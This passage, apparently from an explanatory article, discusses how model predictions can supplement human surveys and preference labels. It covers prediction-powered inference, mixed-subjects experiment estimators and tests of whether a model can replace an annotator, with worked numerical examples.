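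Other tests have given similar results. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers on two large surveys, and adding model predictions was worth up to 14% more respondents. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, examined 83 outcomes from two American surveys, generating predictions from census data on people's backgrounds. For averages, predictions from conventional machine learning were worth 7 to 12% more respondents, and those from language models were worth less. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, combined several models' predictions in experiments reduced to 75 participants. They matched the usual precision with up to 20% fewer participants, so each one was worth up to 1.25 participants in a standard analysis.

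Better models may add more to a human sample, but people's inconsistency limits the gain. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, expects smaller gains for surveys and experiments than for labelling text, because people's own answers are noisier. For the digital twins built from 500 answers, about 61% of the variance between people on a question was stable. A model that predicted all of the stable variance and none of the rest would make a sample of 1,000 people about as precise as one of 2,600. Preference labels probably resemble surveys more than text labelling in this respect, because annotators often contradict their own ratings.

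A developer also has to collect enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has those answers would be just as happy to use them alone. At a correlation of 0.2, the researcher nearly always would be, since the model saves the cost of only 42 people per thousand. The guide to AI judges mentioned above sets 0.2 as the lowest r² at which a judge is worth using, which means a correlation of about 0.45.

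Savings also differ between questions, so it makes sense to ask more people about the ones a model predicts badly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) offers a way to identify these questions in advance, using earlier surveys that have both human and model answers.

### One question for many people, or many comparisons

The correlation of 0.20 between digital twins and their humans was measured across different people answering the same question. In preference labelling, the cases usually differ too, which can raise the correlation considerably.

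Suppose that some of the variation in people's judgments comes from differences between pairs of responses, since nearly everyone agrees that one response is better in some pairs and worse in others. The rest comes from differences between people judging the same pair. A model gives one answer per pair and knows nothing about the people. Across pairs, its answers correlate at 0.8 with the average human judgment. Then

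r over all judgments = 0.8 × √(share of variance between pairs)

| Share of variance between pairs | r over all judgments | 1,000 judgments are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (everybody judges the same pair) | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1,147 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 1,471 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 2,049 |

The same model is useless in the first row and doubles the value of the human sample in the last, even though it predicts individuals' judgments no better. A developer can therefore use it to estimate how often, on average, people prefer one assistant to another over thousands of requests. But to correct the label of a particular pair, the developer needs several people's judgments on that pair, and the relevant correlation is again the low one between people.

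A high correlation between human and predicted ratings can be misleading when the aim is to compare two responses. Suppose some requests are easy, so every response to them gets a high rating, and a model predicts each request's average rating perfectly but gives the same rating to every response to that request. If the standard deviation is 20 points between requests and 10 between responses to the same request, the model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.89. Combined with these predictions, 1,000 human ratings would estimate the average rating as precisely as 5,000 human ratings alone. But the predictions would not improve an estimate of the average difference between two assistants that answer the same requests, because the predicted difference is always zero. Conversely, a model that misses how generous each annotator is may correlate less well with people's ratings but still predict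 the differences well. Chen and colleagues therefore base the calculation for paired designs on the correlation between human and predicted differences, which is the one a developer should measure for preference labels.

### Experiments that mix people and predictions

The model's error can differ between the treatment and control conditions, so each condition needs its own correction. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives a family of estimators for this purpose and shows that they give the right treatment effect on average, even in small samples, if the design meets certain conditions.

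Some of the estimators use the model's predictions for both conditions. The simplest of these, according to van Loon and Kanopka's software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), is

effect = average of (S₁ − S₀) + average of (Y − S₁) in the treatment group − average of (Y − S₀) in the control group

Here Y is a person's answer, and S₁ and S₀ are the model's predictions with and without the treatment. The first average is over additional cases that no person has answered. In the invented experiment where treatment raised the share choosing A from 30% to 40% among people, but from 60% to 75% among simulated participants, the calculation is

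15 + (40 − 75) − (30 − 60) = 10

This is the true effect, although the model's errors of 30 and 35 points didn't cancel on their own.

An estimator that is right on average can still be wrong in a single sample. In the guide's artificial data, the true effect is 0.30. The 200 people alone give an estimate of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.76. The most flexible combined estimator gives 0.18, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.37. This estimate is closer to the truth and its interval is narrower, but a researcher who looked only at significance would miss the effect because the interval includes zero.

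In another example from the guide, a researcher has $5,000, human answers cost $5 each, and predictions cost one cent each. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 additional cases with two predictions each. The expected precision is about what 1,900 people would provide without a model, for the price of 1,000. But the predictions in this example are artificial. They were generated from the human answers and have correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 with them. If the correlation were 0.2 and the researcher wanted a simple average, 970 people and $150 of predictions would provide about the same precision as 1,008 people without a model, barely more than the 1,000 people the budget would cover without predictions.

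### Testing whether a model may replace an annotator

Some developers instead want to know whether they can let a model label the data at all. Omar and colleagues describe two existing tests. The Alternative Annotator Test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others at least about as well as that person does. The Statistical Turing Test checks whether panels that include the model are statistically equivalent to all-human panels. Both tests require the same people to label every item, but in preference data, many people usually judge a few pairs each.

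Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test repeats the following steps many times:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw several human labels, for example three.
3. Replace one of them with the model's label.
4. Compare agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the human ones, using a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

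The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than a set fraction, by default a tenth, in at least about 95% of the repetitions. If people agree at 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so disagreement in the mixed panels may rise to 0.66 and agreement may fall to 0.34. If people agree at 0.90, agreement may fall only to 0.89.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%), though some of the increase may come from having several attempts. Success depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for a decision, so developers have little reason to skip the test.

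Passing the test shows only that the model can supply one label in each panel. In a panel of three, two people can still outvote it. If the model supplies every label, nobody can outvote it, and any systematic error goes straight into the reward model. A model can also pass by agreeing with a typical annotator while getting a smaller group's judgments wrong. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when that matters. They also recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly a shared judgment for the model to match.

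### Single labels, small groups and changed situations

Prediction-powered inference corrects an overall estimate without identifying which of the model's answers were wrong. In the warning example, people preferred the warning in 580 of 1,000 comparisons, while the model labeled it as preferred in 730, so at least 150 of the model's labels disagreed with the human ones. Subtracting 15 points corrects the model's 73% to 58% but doesn't change the individual labels, so a developer who trains a reward model on them still uses all the wrong ones.

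In a related method, Ludwig and colleagues use the calibration sample to predict the model's error from the features of each case, then subtract the predicted error from each answer. If the model overrates the longer response by 12 points, the developer can subtract 12 points from that response's probability in every pair. This could reduce the systematic errors that do the most harm in training, if the developer has identified the relevant features and has enough data to estimate their influence. However, cases with the same features get the same correction, so when two people with the same recorded characteristics disagree about a pair, they get the same corrected label, which is wrong for one of them.

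Each group needs its own calibration sample, because a correction for the whole population would miss errors that cancel between groups, as some of Pew's did. With 50 people from a group, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and adding predictions that correlate only weakly with people's answers barely narrows it. A sample of that size would have revealed the 55-point error in Pew's twins of Hispanic adults on the World Cup, but it would miss a 5-point error, which can decide a close vote.

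As Wei and Zhu stress, the correction makes an estimate more precise for the same target but does not justify extrapolating to a population other than the one sampled. If training leads the assistant to add warnings to most replies and people tire of them, the model's error could grow from 15 points to 30, and the old correction would remove only half of it. Similarly, a hospital that asks a random sample of patients about a planned rule can correct a model's forecast of what the other patients would say about the plan, but not a forecast of what they will choose after living with the rule for a year.
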